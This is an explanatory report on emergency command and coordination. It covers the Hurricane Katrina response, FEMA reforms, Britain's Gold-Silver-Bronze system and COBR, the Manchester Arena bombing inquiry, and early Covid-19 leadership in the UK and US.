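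The plan assumed that a city would run its own emergency and ask the state for help if it ran short, and the state would then ask Washington. Officials call this a "pull" system, and it had worked for 243 major disasters since January 2001. For catastrophes, an annex let federal agencies move supplies toward the area before anyone asked, but the supplies would normally wait at staging areas until state or local officials requested them. A more detailed supplement was still a draft, and it covered only disasters that came with little or no warning, so it would not have applied to a hurricane that forecasters had tracked for days.

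Planners had already imagined a flood much like Katrina's. In July 2004, as many as 300 officials spent a week working through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. They concluded that it could threaten 60,000 lives and trap hundreds of thousands of people. The exercise was closer to a planning workshop than a drill. The federal government took nearly five years to approve the first funds, and some follow-up sessions were delayed for lack of as little as $15,000 for travel. Work resumed in late July 2005, a month before Katrina, with the plans still unfinished. The exercise also left out one of the hardest problems, how to evacuate some 100,000 residents without cars from the city before a storm.

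### August 27 to September 3

The times below are local to New Orleans, an hour behind Washington.

| Date | In Louisiana | Federal action and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sat., Aug. 27 | Mayor Ray Nagin calls for a voluntary evacuation | President Bush declares an emergency for Louisiana |
| Sun., Aug. 28 | Nagin makes the evacuation mandatory; by midnight at least 10,000 people are in the Superdome, the city's stadium | Bush declares emergencies for Mississippi and Alabama |
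| Mon., Aug. 29 | 6:10 a.m.: landfall. 8:12 a.m.: the local Weather Service hears of a levee breach. 5 p.m.: a FEMA official sees the flooding from a helicopter | 5 p.m.: Homeland Security's operations center reports no breaches. 11:02 p.m.: the FEMA official's account reaches the White House in writing |
| Tue., Aug. 30 | Flooding closes the city's emergency operations center | 5 a.m.: the operations center reports several breaches. Secretary Michael Chertoff declares an Incident of National Significance |
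| Wed., Aug. 31 | Buses begin to reach the Superdome in the evening | The health secretary declares a public health emergency |
| Thu., Sept. 1 | The Superdome evacuation continues | About 3,000 active-duty troops are in the disaster area |
| Fri., Sept. 2 | The National Guard brings food, water and order to the convention center | Bush and Governor Kathleen Blanco discuss who should command the troops, without agreeing |
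| Sat., Sept. 3 | The Guard empties the convention center in eight hours, and the last large group leaves the Superdome | The Pentagon takes on more of the supply work |

At 5 p.m. on Monday, Marty Bahamonde of FEMA could see from above that the city was flooded, while the operations center in Washington was telling the White House that the levees appeared to have held. The Weather Service had heard of a breach almost nine hours earlier. The center had received conflicting reports all day, partly because observers confused a breach with water running over the top of a levee. A breach can keep filling the city long after the water has dropped too low to run over the top. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, testified that he phoned the White House that evening, so someone there may have known before the written report arrived. Many senior Homeland Security officials said they did not learn how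 bad things were until Tuesday, and some at the Pentagon did not hear about the breaches until Wednesday.

The White House report argues that search and rescue was the first priority whether or not the levees had broken. That is fair for the helicopter crews, but less convincing for buses, food and water, which took days to arrange and which somebody needed to order on Monday.

The Superdome had little food to spare. On Sunday, Louisiana asked FEMA for 109,440 meals for the stadium, but only 43,776 arrived before the wind turned the trucks back. The National Guard had brought about 10,000 more. Over 20,000 people eventually took refuge there, so there were fewer than three meals for each person, and some people stayed for most of a week.

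The reports differ on why the buses were late. According to the White House, FEMA staff at the Superdome asked for buses on Tuesday, and the agency passed the request to the Department of Transportation within an hour. The Senate committee found that Blanco had asked Brown for buses on Monday and that Brown had promised 500 within hours, but FEMA did not tell the department to send any until early Wednesday. The state was also at fault, because its transportation department was responsible for evacuation and had prepared nothing.

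The White House and Senate reports also disagree about the convention center. The White House report says the city never meant it to be a shelter and that people went there because it was a large building on high ground. The Senate committee says Nagin opened it on Tuesday as a second refuge, supplied no food or water, and told state and federal officials little or nothing about it. About 19,000 people gathered there. In both accounts, the people who could have sent supplies did not know the crowd was there.

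### Who could give orders

The National Response Plan was unclear even about what activated it. Under one passage, Bush's emergency declaration put Chertoff in charge of federal coordination from Saturday. Under another, Chertoff had to declare an Incident of National Significance, which he did on Tuesday, the first time anyone had done so. It was also unclear what anyone should do differently after that declaration. The House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) concluded that Chertoff had carried out his duties under the plan late, ineffectively or not at all. He never invoked the plan's catastrophe annex. The Senate committee thought that doing so would have encouraged agencies to act before being asked.

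The plan also created two senior federal posts in the field. In each state, a federal coordinating officer had legal authority over disaster aid. A principal federal official represented Chertoff and was supposed to oversee the whole federal effort, but could not give the coordinating officers orders. On Tuesday, Chertoff made Brown the principal federal official. Brown could direct the coordinating officers anyway because he ran FEMA, but he avoided talking to Chertoff and reported to White House staff instead. On Wednesday evening, almost 60 hours after landfall, Brown was still drawing up an organization chart.

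Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard replaced Brown in the field on September 9. Allen had no authority over the coordinating officers until September 21, when he became one. In the meantime, agencies that disliked his instructions could ask their headquarters in Washington to reverse them. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security also argued over which of them led federal law enforcement.

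The troops had two chains of command as well. National Guard soldiers worked for the governors, and active-duty troops under Lieutenant General Russel Honoré worked for the president. For the first two days, the military's Northern Command did not know which Guard units were on the ground. FEMA asked the Pentagon for help without knowing whether Guard units were already doing the same work.

The White House report says that the split command hindered the response and calls for a more unified one. The Senate committee agreed that the deployments were poorly coordinated but found that the separate commands eventually worked well because the commanders cooperated. The White House had argued with Blanco over who should control the troops, so its conclusion deserves some caution. Both accounts suggest that early gaps in information did more damage than the lack of a single commander. Regular contact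 between the two headquarters could have filled many of those gaps without changing who commanded whom.

### Waiting for requests

A pull system works only if someone can make requests. After the flood closed the city's operations center, Nagin's office worked from a Hyatt hotel and had no reliable contact with anyone outside the hotel for nearly two days. Helicopter crews dropped messages in bottles to people on the ground. Mutual aid also failed because the neighboring parishes and counties needed help themselves.

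Louisiana could still have asked for more while its phones worked. Blanco wrote to Bush before landfall that the storm would overwhelm the state, but her letter did not specifically ask for help moving people without transportation. The next day, a senior state official told the federal government that the state had no unmet needs. Better requests would have helped, but the process was still slow. Getting active-duty troops or equipment to a disaster took 21 steps, although the Pentagon began acting on spoken orders that week and left the paperwork for later.

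The system also struggled to use help that nobody had requested. The New Orleans fire department owned no boats and the police owned five. The Department of the Interior offered 300, with crews who knew how to handle them in shallow water, but its offers apparently never reached the people running the rescue because the plan did not list Interior as a search and rescue agency. The Salvation Army could not get a liaison into the state's operations center. Officials did not always let in Catholic Charities staff either, though FEMA had trained them.

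Quarantelli and other disaster sociologists would expect much of this, as well as the panic among officials about crime. Some looting and violence occurred, but the White House report acknowledges that violent crime was less common than early reports claimed. Top city officials had repeated exaggerated stories. On Wednesday, most of the city's police switched from searching for survivors to dealing with looters, and medical teams withdrew from some missions, fearing for their safety.

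### Too many organizations for one hierarchy

Few of the people who were supposed to run the federal structure had practiced with it. Louisiana emergency managers and National Guard members were taking basic ICS classes two days after the storm hit. Federal staff in Baton Rouge also had to learn ICS on the job, in an office that was still being set up two weeks after landfall. The government had held only one large exercise of the National Response Plan, in April 2005, and Homeland Security's inspector general found that participants at all levels fundamentally misunderstood the plan and NIMS. At FEMA, 15 to 20 percent of the 2,500 posts were empty, and eight of the ten regions had acting directors.

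More training would have helped, but perhaps not enough. In *The Response to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan argues that the response failed, despite four years of heightened attention to homeland security, because the network of responders was too large and varied for a single hierarchy. Hundreds of organizations took part, many of them voluntary, and nobody had a full list of who was there or what they could do. The local command in New Orleans, from which an ICS structure should have grown, had largely collapsed, and outside organizations arrived faster than anyone could assign them roles.

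Federal agencies also built two structures at once, one based on ICS and the other on the plan's 15 kinds of work, which did not fit neatly into ICS. Yet Moynihan notes that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned whether ICS was basically sound. The White House's main remedy was to require everyone who managed incidents to learn ICS.

Supporters of ICS can reasonably say that Katrina didn't test a working hierarchy because there wasn't one. They can also point out that the response improved in September. A joint law enforcement command opened in New Orleans on September 6, and the next day Allen set up a forward headquarters on a ship there. Until then, the federal field office had been almost 80 miles away. But by then rescuers had reached most of the people on rooftops, and supplies and troops were arriving in large numbers, so it is hard to say how much the new structure contributed.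 Moynihan's argument concerns the first week, when a central command would have been most useful but was hardest to set up.

### The Coast Guard

The Coast Guard acted without waiting for that structure, because it had its own authority to rescue people in danger and needed no request from a governor or assignment from FEMA. It moved crews and aircraft out of the storm's path but kept them close enough to return quickly, and it shifted its New Orleans command center to St. Louis. Helicopters from Mobile, Alabama, were pulling people off roofs and out of trees on the first night.

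GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006) credits the service with saving more than 33,500 of the estimated 60,000 people stranded by the storm, over six times the number it rescues in an average year. The total includes evacuations as well as rescues from the water or rooftops. FEMA's urban search teams, which train for collapsed buildings and had no boats, rescued about 6,500 people.

The Senate committee attributed the Coast Guard's success to planning and training, careful placement of people and equipment, and front-line leaders who could make their own decisions. It saw the same traits in some private companies that restored services quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FEMA, because the Coast Guard does search and rescue every day and owns its helicopters, while FEMA had to borrow almost everything it used.

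Acting independently also caused problems. The rescue agencies had no joint command, so several teams searched some areas while nobody searched others. Rescuers followed a method from the Pam workshops and took survivors to high ground, where other agencies were supposed to provide food, water and transportation. Often nobody had told those agencies where the survivors were. Some people waited in 98-degree heat on a highway interchange near the Superdome. Moving a family to a shelter in Texas requires several organizations to know about one another's work, even though a single crew can rescue that family from a roof on its own authority.

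### The 2006 reform and Hurricane Maria

The Senate committee wanted to dissolve FEMA and create a new agency, according to GovTech's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*. Congress strengthened FEMA instead. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed in October 2006, kept the agency inside Homeland Security but restored the preparedness work that the department had taken away. The act required the head of FEMA to have experience in emergency management and made that person the president's principal adviser on the subject. It also barred the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing FEMA's functions or its ability to perform them.

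The most direct response to Katrina was a new power to send help without a specific request when lives were at stake. Congress also settled the dispute between the two field posts. The White House had wanted to give the principal federal official enough authority to do the job, but the act confirmed that this official could not direct the coordinating officers, and Congress later barred spending on the post in declared disasters. In 2008, a shorter National Response Framework replaced the National Response Plan.

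The new arrangements worked fairly well when Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, but both state governments were still functioning. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, was a harder test. Hurricane Harvey had hit Texas less than four weeks earlier, followed by Hurricane Irma. Maria knocked out power and most communications across the island, so local officials again could not easily report what they needed.

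This time the act let FEMA respond without waiting for a request, and the agency took over much of the supply work that a state or territory would normally do. But the act could not guarantee that FEMA would have enough supplies and trained people. FEMA had already sent more than 80 percent of the stock in its Puerto Rico warehouse to Irma's victims, mostly in the Virgin Islands. GAO found that in October 2017, with staff spread across several disasters, 54 percent of those deployed did not meet FEMA's standards for the jobs they were doing. Researchers later estimated that Maria had caused 2,975 deaths, more than Katrina. Many of those people died in the months without reliable power or medical care, so a faster response in the first week would have saved only some of them.

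### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Trump raised the possibility of abolishing FEMA and set up a council to review it. In May, the administration dismissed the agency's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, the day after he told Congress he did not think abolishing FEMA was in the public's interest. The agency lost about a tenth of its staff in the first half of that year.

By August 2026, GAO was warning that FEMA was at risk of failure (Frank, 2026, *GAO*). The auditors found "critically low staffing" and an agency operating "in uncertainty and confusion". FEMA had cut staff without considering how this would affect its response to future disasters, and it had no strategic workforce plan to work out how many people it needed (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). The Senate committee had also identified staff shortages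 as a weakness after Katrina.

The Trump administration had also planned to cut FEMA's workforce by half. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that the plan violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). The ruling came near the usual peak of the Atlantic hurricane season and could not by itself bring back the experienced staff who had already left.

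## Britain's COBR and Gold-Silver-Bronze command

Britain, unlike the United States, has never required its emergency services to join a single command structure such as ICS. At the scene, the police, fire and ambulance services each keep their own chain of command, but all divide it into the same three levels, called Gold, Silver and Bronze. In London, ministers and officials handle the worst emergencies through COBR, the central crisis meeting named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the lowest suitable level makes the decisions, and higher levels, including COBR, step in only when they can add something.

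### Gold, Silver and Bronze

London's Metropolitan Police devised the Gold, Silver and Bronze levels after the October 1985 riot on the Broadwater Farm housing estate, where rioters killed a police officer, Keith Blakelock. Until then the force had commanded by rank, and when a sudden riot drew in many senior officers, it could be unclear who was in charge. The new system assigned command by role. Gold decides what the operation should achieve, Silver plans how to achieve it, and each Bronze carries out one part of the plan. A Silver can direct a Bronze of higher rank. The College of Policing's *Command structures* (2013) describes this as the recognized national system, which other emergency services also use, sometimes under the names strategic, tactical and operational.

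Suppose a gas explosion brings down one end of an apartment building. The police Gold, at headquarters, decides that the priorities are to save lives, keep the route to the hospital open and preserve evidence. The police Silver decides where the cordon goes and which street the ambulances will use. One Bronze runs the cordon and another directs traffic. The fire and ambulance services have their own Golds, Silvers and Bronzes. If the fire Silver thinks gas is still leaking and wants a wider cordon, the fire Silver has to persuade the police Silver, because neither can order the other to do anything.

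Under ICS, one operations chief would direct all of these crews and answer to a single commander or to joint commanders with a common plan. In the British system, the Gold commanders in a large emergency meet as a Strategic Coordinating Group, which the police usually chair. The group agrees on a strategy but can't command its members. This avoids the bargaining over who is in charge that Moynihan worried about, since nobody gives up authority. But it works only if the commanders find one another quickly and keep talking.

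Since 2012, a national program has tried to get police, fire and ambulance commanders to work together in emergencies. Under its doctrine, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), commanders should meet in one place, speak plainly, coordinate their plans, assess risks together and maintain a shared understanding of events. All three services in Manchester had adopted JESIP by 2017.

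### The Manchester Arena bombing

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber attacked people leaving an Ariana Grande concert at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people in the City Room, a foyer outside the hall. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, cites a police estimate that 237 survivors were physically injured. The table draws on evidence to the inquiry, including hearings covered by The Independent and in the Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021), and on the Fire Brigades Union's *Bomb attack Manchester Arena Kerslake review team report*.

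| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31 p.m. | The bomb explodes |
| 10:47 p.m. | The police duty officer declares a suspected gun attack but does not tell the fire and ambulance services |
| By about 11 p.m. | The transport police and the ambulance service each declare a major incident |
| About 11:10 p.m. | Only one paramedic has worked in the foyer so far |
| 11:39 p.m. | The last living casualty leaves the foyer |
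| 12:37 a.m. | The first fire crews arrive |
| About 1 a.m. | Greater Manchester Police declare a major incident |

Transport police officers already in the building ran to the foyer. More than enough police soon joined them, but the foyer was short of paramedics and stretchers. In remarks to reporters published by Professional Security, Saunders said police officers and members of the public carried people out on railings and pieces of cardboard. Quarantelli would have expected this improvisation, but fire crews, who carried rescue stretchers and trauma dressings, could have moved the injured faster and more safely.

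Much of the trouble began with an overloaded officer, Inspector Dale Sexton. As force duty officer, he ran the first stage of any major response by Greater Manchester Police. He declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by gunmen moving through an area. The plan divides the scene into zones, and only trained firearms officers may enter the most dangerous one. Sexton did not tell the other services or keep the declaration under review, and the police did not mark out the zones early on. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022) quotes the inquiry's finding that he "quickly became overburdened". Six months before the attack, police inspectors reviewing the force's plans had warned an assistant chief constable that a gun attack could overwhelm the duty officer.

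Fire and ambulance staff tried to reach Sexton and failed, according to Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry*. They had no good alternative because the services had not agreed on a rendezvous point, the police had not set up a forward command post where senior officers could meet, and the three control rooms had no shared radio channel. Jacques (2022), in *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*, lists all of these among the inquiry's twelve key failures.

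The fire service's delay followed from this, and from its own mistakes. Andy Berry, the fire officer on duty to liaise with the other services, could not find out whether gunmen were at large. He sent the engines to a fire station three miles from the arena to wait for better information. The regional fire control room had some of that information but did not pass it on, and no senior fire officer took charge while it still mattered. ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021) reported that Berry told the inquiry there had been "a massive breakdown in communications". At an earlier hearing, the inquiry had heard that Operation Plato kept the crews away because national guidance required it. This explanation is hard to accept given the later finding that Sexton never told the fire service he had declared Plato, although fear of a gunman clearly influenced the fire officers.

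Andrea Bradbury, who had retired from counterterrorism policing two months before, could have helped to settle the question. She was waiting in the foyer for her daughter when the bomb injured her legs. She recognized a single explosion and saw no sign of a shooting. She phoned the on-call counterterrorism officer in neighboring Lancashire three times to report this, and later went to the Manchester police headquarters to report it in person. Commanders had no obvious way to use a report from someone outside the response, and they would still have had to check it.

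ICS might not have done better, because a single commander would also have needed a working radio channel and time to answer calls. But its liaison officer and operations chief take work off the commander, and Sexton badly needed that help.

ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* reports that the services had also failed to work together in earlier exercises and real emergencies. Their doctrine was sound, but staff did not use it by habit, much like the American counties that adopted NIMS on paper. Saunders concluded that JESIP had almost completely failed that night. According to Alalouff, better coordination and less caution might have saved one victim, and possibly two. The others died of injuries that no response could have treated in time.

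The inquiry's volume on the emergency response made 149 recommendations, covering joint training and exercises, radio links between control rooms, support for the duty officer, and the "care gap" between an injury and the arrival of professional help. Greater Manchester's control rooms now have a shared channel, and a fire liaison officer works alongside the police duty officer, much as Chris Combs of the FBI stood beside the commander at the Pentagon. The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* promised that such a delay "will never happen again". When an attacker struck a Manchester synagogue in October 2025, police declared a major incident within minutes, compared with two and a half hours after the arena attack. This is encouraging, but the synagogue attack was smaller and ended quickly, so it tested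 the new arrangements less.

### Who convenes COBR and what it can order

Prime Minister Theresa May chaired COBR the morning after the Manchester bombing, hours after the last survivor left the foyer. COBR decides what the national government will do and is too far from the scene to direct a rescue. Most emergencies never reach it. The UK government's crisis handbook, *The Amber Book* (2025), sets out three tiers.

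| Tier | When it applies | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Most fires, accidents and other emergencies with local effects | Emergency services, local councils and health bodies |
| Lead department | One sector is badly hit, or local responders need national help | The ministry responsible for that risk |
| COBR | The effects are national and cross several sectors, or existing plans do not fit | The Cabinet Office coordinates, and the lead department handles the main problem |

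The lead-department rule assigns each risk to the ministry that normally handles that subject. The Treasury, for example, would lead on a failure of the financial system. The environment ministry leads the response to a serious flood, but the local government ministry leads the recovery. If the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office coordinates until the prime minister's office chooses a department. The rule puts experts in charge and lets Parliament know whom to question. It works less well when an emergency spreads well beyond one ministry's subject.

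The prime minister's office decides whether to activate COBR, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The handbook's thresholds are only a guide. One of them is "significant reputational risk for the UK", which no instrument can measure. Emergency action levels at a nuclear plant leave much less to judgment, but they apply only to that kind of plant, while COBR must handle emergencies ranging from storms to wars.

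COBR has no fixed membership. Officials usually meet first to work out what ministers need to decide. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the head of the lead department then chairs the ministers' meeting. Staff prepare a single summary of the known facts for everyone at the meeting. The government's chief scientific adviser brings advice from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which does not make decisions itself.

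A ministerial meeting of COBR is a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind every minister in the government. It can commit troops, money and departmental staff within an hour or two, without the long exchanges between departments that slowed the US federal response to Hurricane Katrina. But it cannot tell a chief constable how to deploy officers, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland keep control of devolved matters, including health. Their ministers may attend by invitation.

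COBR has no emergency powers of its own. Emergency powers come from legislation, chiefly the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 1 of the act sorts local responders into two categories. Emergency services, councils and health bodies must assess risks and make plans, while utilities and transport companies mainly have to cooperate and share information. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage, existing law is not enough and the need is urgent. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. They cannot ban strikes or force anyone into military service.

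According to the appendices to *The Amber Book*, the lead department drafts the regulations and the Cabinet Office gathers comments from the rest of the government. No government has ever used Part 2. In 2020, ministers relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead. They had enough time to pass a law, and powers that lapse after 30 days were poorly suited to a pandemic.

### COBR and Covid-19

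COBR first met about Covid-19 on January 24, 2020, a week before Britain announced its first cases. The Institute for Government's *UK government coronavirus decision making* explains that the health department led the government's work through January and February. Health Secretary Matt Hancock chaired the early meetings. This followed the government's 2010 doctrine, which had COBR coordinate the response to a serious emergency "under the leadership of the lead government department". Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting until March 2.

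The *Pandemic Influenza Response Plan* (2014) had put a different committee in charge. The National Security Council's subcommittee on threats and hazards was to coordinate the government, choose countermeasures and set priorities. The government removed that subcommittee in July 2019, six months before the pandemic.

In a November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, called February 2020 a lost month and concluded that all four governments had done too little, too late. Citing modeling, it estimated that a lockdown on March 16 instead of March 23 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The number depends on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in that wave, because infections were doubling every few days.

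COBR was meeting before Britain had any known cases, so slow activation does not explain the delay. But its meetings did not commit anyone to act. There was no agreed number of cases or hospital admissions at which the prime minister had to take over from the health secretary or departments had to prepare for a lockdown. The inquiry also described a toxic and chaotic culture around Johnson, which a better committee might not have fixed.

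In mid-March, Johnson set up four ministerial groups, for health, other public services, the economy and international matters. In early summer he replaced them with two Cabinet committees. He chaired Covid-S, which set strategy, while a Cabinet Office minister chaired Covid-O, which dealt with policy and operations. COBR did not meet between May and September.

The change made sense because COBR suits a few urgent decisions about a short event, such as whether to send troops to a flooded town. By the summer of 2020, ministers needed to plan school openings, testing and financial support months ahead, which required regular papers and a permanent staff. The government now acknowledges in *The Little Amber Book* (2025), a summary of its crisis doctrine, that COBR is "not designed to be in effect for sustained periods of time".

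The leaders of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had attended COBR but were not regular members of the new committees, Covid-S and Covid-O. They controlled health policy in their own nations, and the four governments increasingly set different rules. Ministers also had to design the new arrangements during the emergency, which a standing organization should make unnecessary.

### Planning for influenza

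In her first report, in July 2024, Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. Planners assumed they could not stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. They gave little thought to preventing the spread through mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, and almost none to a lockdown.

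The 2017 National Risk Register gave planners further reason to focus on influenza. It allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. A 2016 exercise on MERS, another coronavirus, had raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing, but officials did not build the capacity to do either on a large scale.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. It says this made the response ineffective, which is too strong, since Britain was the first country to begin vaccinating people with a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine. The planners were also right that influenza was a serious danger, but they were wrong to base the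 country's capabilities on one scenario.

Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead-department rule for "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect nearly every part of national life, and put the Cabinet Office in charge. She also called for a new independent body to advise on preparedness, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

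The government accepted part of this. *The Amber Book*, which replaced the 2010 doctrine in April 2025, gives the Cabinet Office the leading role in whole-system crises, while the lead department stays on for its expertise and handles the main effects, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. The two also sponsor the planning together. The UK government (2025) said in an update on Hallett's recommendations that internal plans for each catastrophic risk define who does what. Those plans might make responsibilities clear, but outsiders cannot check them. A parliamentary committee studying the National Security Strategy encountered "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security.

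The new doctrine also deals with the improvised changes of 2020. Officials must start planning the handover from COBR early in a crisis and set thresholds for making it. The default for a long whole-system crisis is now a pair of committees modeled on Covid-S and Covid-O, though the prime minister can choose a different structure.

More of the staff are permanent as well. An internal review had warned that nothing ensured people at the center of government carried their experience from one crisis to the next. It called for a permanent crisis team in the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*. In 2025 the government merged its long-term resilience staff with the unit that runs COBR to form COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, says a crisis management program has trained more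 than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, along with ministers.

These people get regular practice. In the year before the report, COBR supported responses to emergencies including the synagogue attack, three winter storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a ship with hantavirus on board. But most were short, so they gave little practice in running the committees meant for a long crisis.

In its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the UK government admitted that the country had not been as prepared for Covid-19 as it should have been. The government promised to keep measuring how prepared the country is, help the public and businesses get ready, and strengthen the public bodies that respond. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, whereas the worst case was once based on influenza alone.

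Exercise Pegasus, held in the autumn of 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Over three main days, it involved national departments, the devolved governments, local responders, businesses, charities and academics. The last comparable exercise had been in 2016, so Hallett's three-year schedule would make them much more frequent. The first findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the government planned to publish a full report that winter.

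The National Capabilities Assessment examines whether the government could do what a severe emergency would require, rather than ranking dangers. It is broader than any single exercise. In 2026 it compared 23 response capabilities with what a reasonable worst case would demand. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the departments' answers.

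Capabilities such as evacuation and emergency communications are useful in many emergencies, including ones nobody predicted, so this approach could help avoid another influenza mistake. But the worst cases still come from the government's own list of risks, which, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" from the assessment, but its progress report does not include those findings or the scores for any of the 23 capabilities. The department has also begun to develop panels of outside experts to examine plans for the worst crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

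## The United States in early 2020: a pandemic without a standing coordinator

Britain had a crisis committee ready to meet when Covid-19 appeared. U.S. plans named the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to lead a pandemic response, but no senior White House official worked only on pandemics. The United States documented its first case on January 20, 2020. Over the next two months, President Trump put the health secretary in charge, then the vice president, then FEMA.

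### What existed in January 2020

On paper, the country looked well prepared. In October 2019, the researchers behind the Global Health Security Index ranked it first among 195 countries.

| In place by January 2020 | What was missing |
|---|---|
| A White House playbook from 2016 | Any duty to use it |
| A preparedness office inside HHS, which also ran the national medical stockpile | Power to assign work to other departments, and money to pay them for it |
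| Federal pandemic plans from 2017 and 2018 that named HHS as leader | An organization chart for a response led by HHS |
| Biodefense staff on the National Security Council, in a unit that also covered weapons | A senior director who worked only on health threats |
| About 12 million usable N95 masks, which filter out fine particles | Most of the 3.5 billion that HHS thought a severe pandemic might require |

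The Obama White House wrote the playbook after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Officials who followed it would have asked early whether health workers had enough protective equipment and what would signal that supplies were running out. Trump's staff received a briefing on it in his first year. Politico later reported that it was then "thrown onto a shelf", and the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) repeats the phrase. The administration answered that newer plans had replaced it.

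The playbook may also not have helped much. In its 2023 book *Lessons from the Covid War*, the Covid Crisis Group complained that the playbook listed questions without explaining how to do anything. The group's 34 experts spoke with nearly 300 people for the book.

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, HHS ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and it then spread across the country. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and over 100 private organizations. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), evaluators kept logs, collected participants' comments, and compared participants' decisions with the official plans.

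Participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what. HHS and FEMA each sent briefings to the National Security Council, so it was unclear which were official. The two agencies also used different information systems, and states did not know which channel to use for requests.

Some of this came from the law. When the president declares a disaster under the Stafford Act, FEMA can draw on a dedicated fund and pay other agencies to do specific jobs. HHS had no such power, and nobody in the exercise was sure the act covered a pandemic. HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other medical supplies. It also warned that the country could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and that imports would not make up the shortage.

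The events of 2020 confirmed most of the exercise's findings, although HHS had designed and reviewed the exercise itself and had an obvious interest in concluding that it needed more power and money. A more serious weakness was that the exercise began 47 days after the first American case, equivalent to March 7 in the real pandemic, and so skipped the weeks in which testing went wrong. The head of the preparedness office signed the findings on December 9, 2019, which left almost no time to act on them.

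### The dispute over the 2018 merger

After Ebola, the Obama administration set up a separate National Security Council directorate for global health security and biodefense. In May 2018, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it with the staff who worked on arms control and weapons of mass destruction. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left.

In March 2020, Beth Cameron, the first head of the health directorate, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the merger had left no clear White House structure to oversee the response and had cost valuable time. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the council's staff had grown too large, the three groups' work overlapped, and combining them had strengthened biodefense. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told Congress that he would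 not necessarily call the change a mistake, but it would be nice if the office were still there.

Cameron and Morrison were each defending their own work. The best evidence for Morrison is that the merged White House staff did raise the alarm. The *New York Times* reported that the staff received intelligence warnings in early January and within weeks were discussing whether to keep people home from work. Cameron's complaint, however, was largely about rank. A senior director who works only on health threats can call departments together and keep pressing them, which is harder for specialists whose boss also has to deal with nuclear weapons. The merger probably reduced attention to health threats and slowed the response somewhat, but it can't explain the faulty test or the lack of stockpiled supplies.

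### Who led, and when

Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, a study for Congress, trace the changes in leadership.

| Date in 2020 | Overall leader | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Health Secretary Alex Azar | Trump announces a White House task force with Azar as chairman |
| January 31 | Azar | Azar declares a public health emergency |
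| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence | Pence takes over the whole response, but Azar still chairs the task force |
| March 13 | HHS | Trump declares a nationwide Stafford Act emergency, and FEMA handles the aid |
| March 19 | FEMA | FEMA takes over the federal response, while HHS keeps the medical side |
| March 20 | FEMA | Four officials from FEMA and HHS form a group to make joint decisions |

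FEMA had little warning that it would be put in charge. On March 4, it was readying more than 50 teams to help the states, but it was not on the task force or preparing for a Stafford Act declaration. It declined to testify at a House hearing because it thought it had little to say. On March 13, HHS released a version of the national pandemic plan adapted to Covid-19, with itself as leader, but FEMA took over on March 19.

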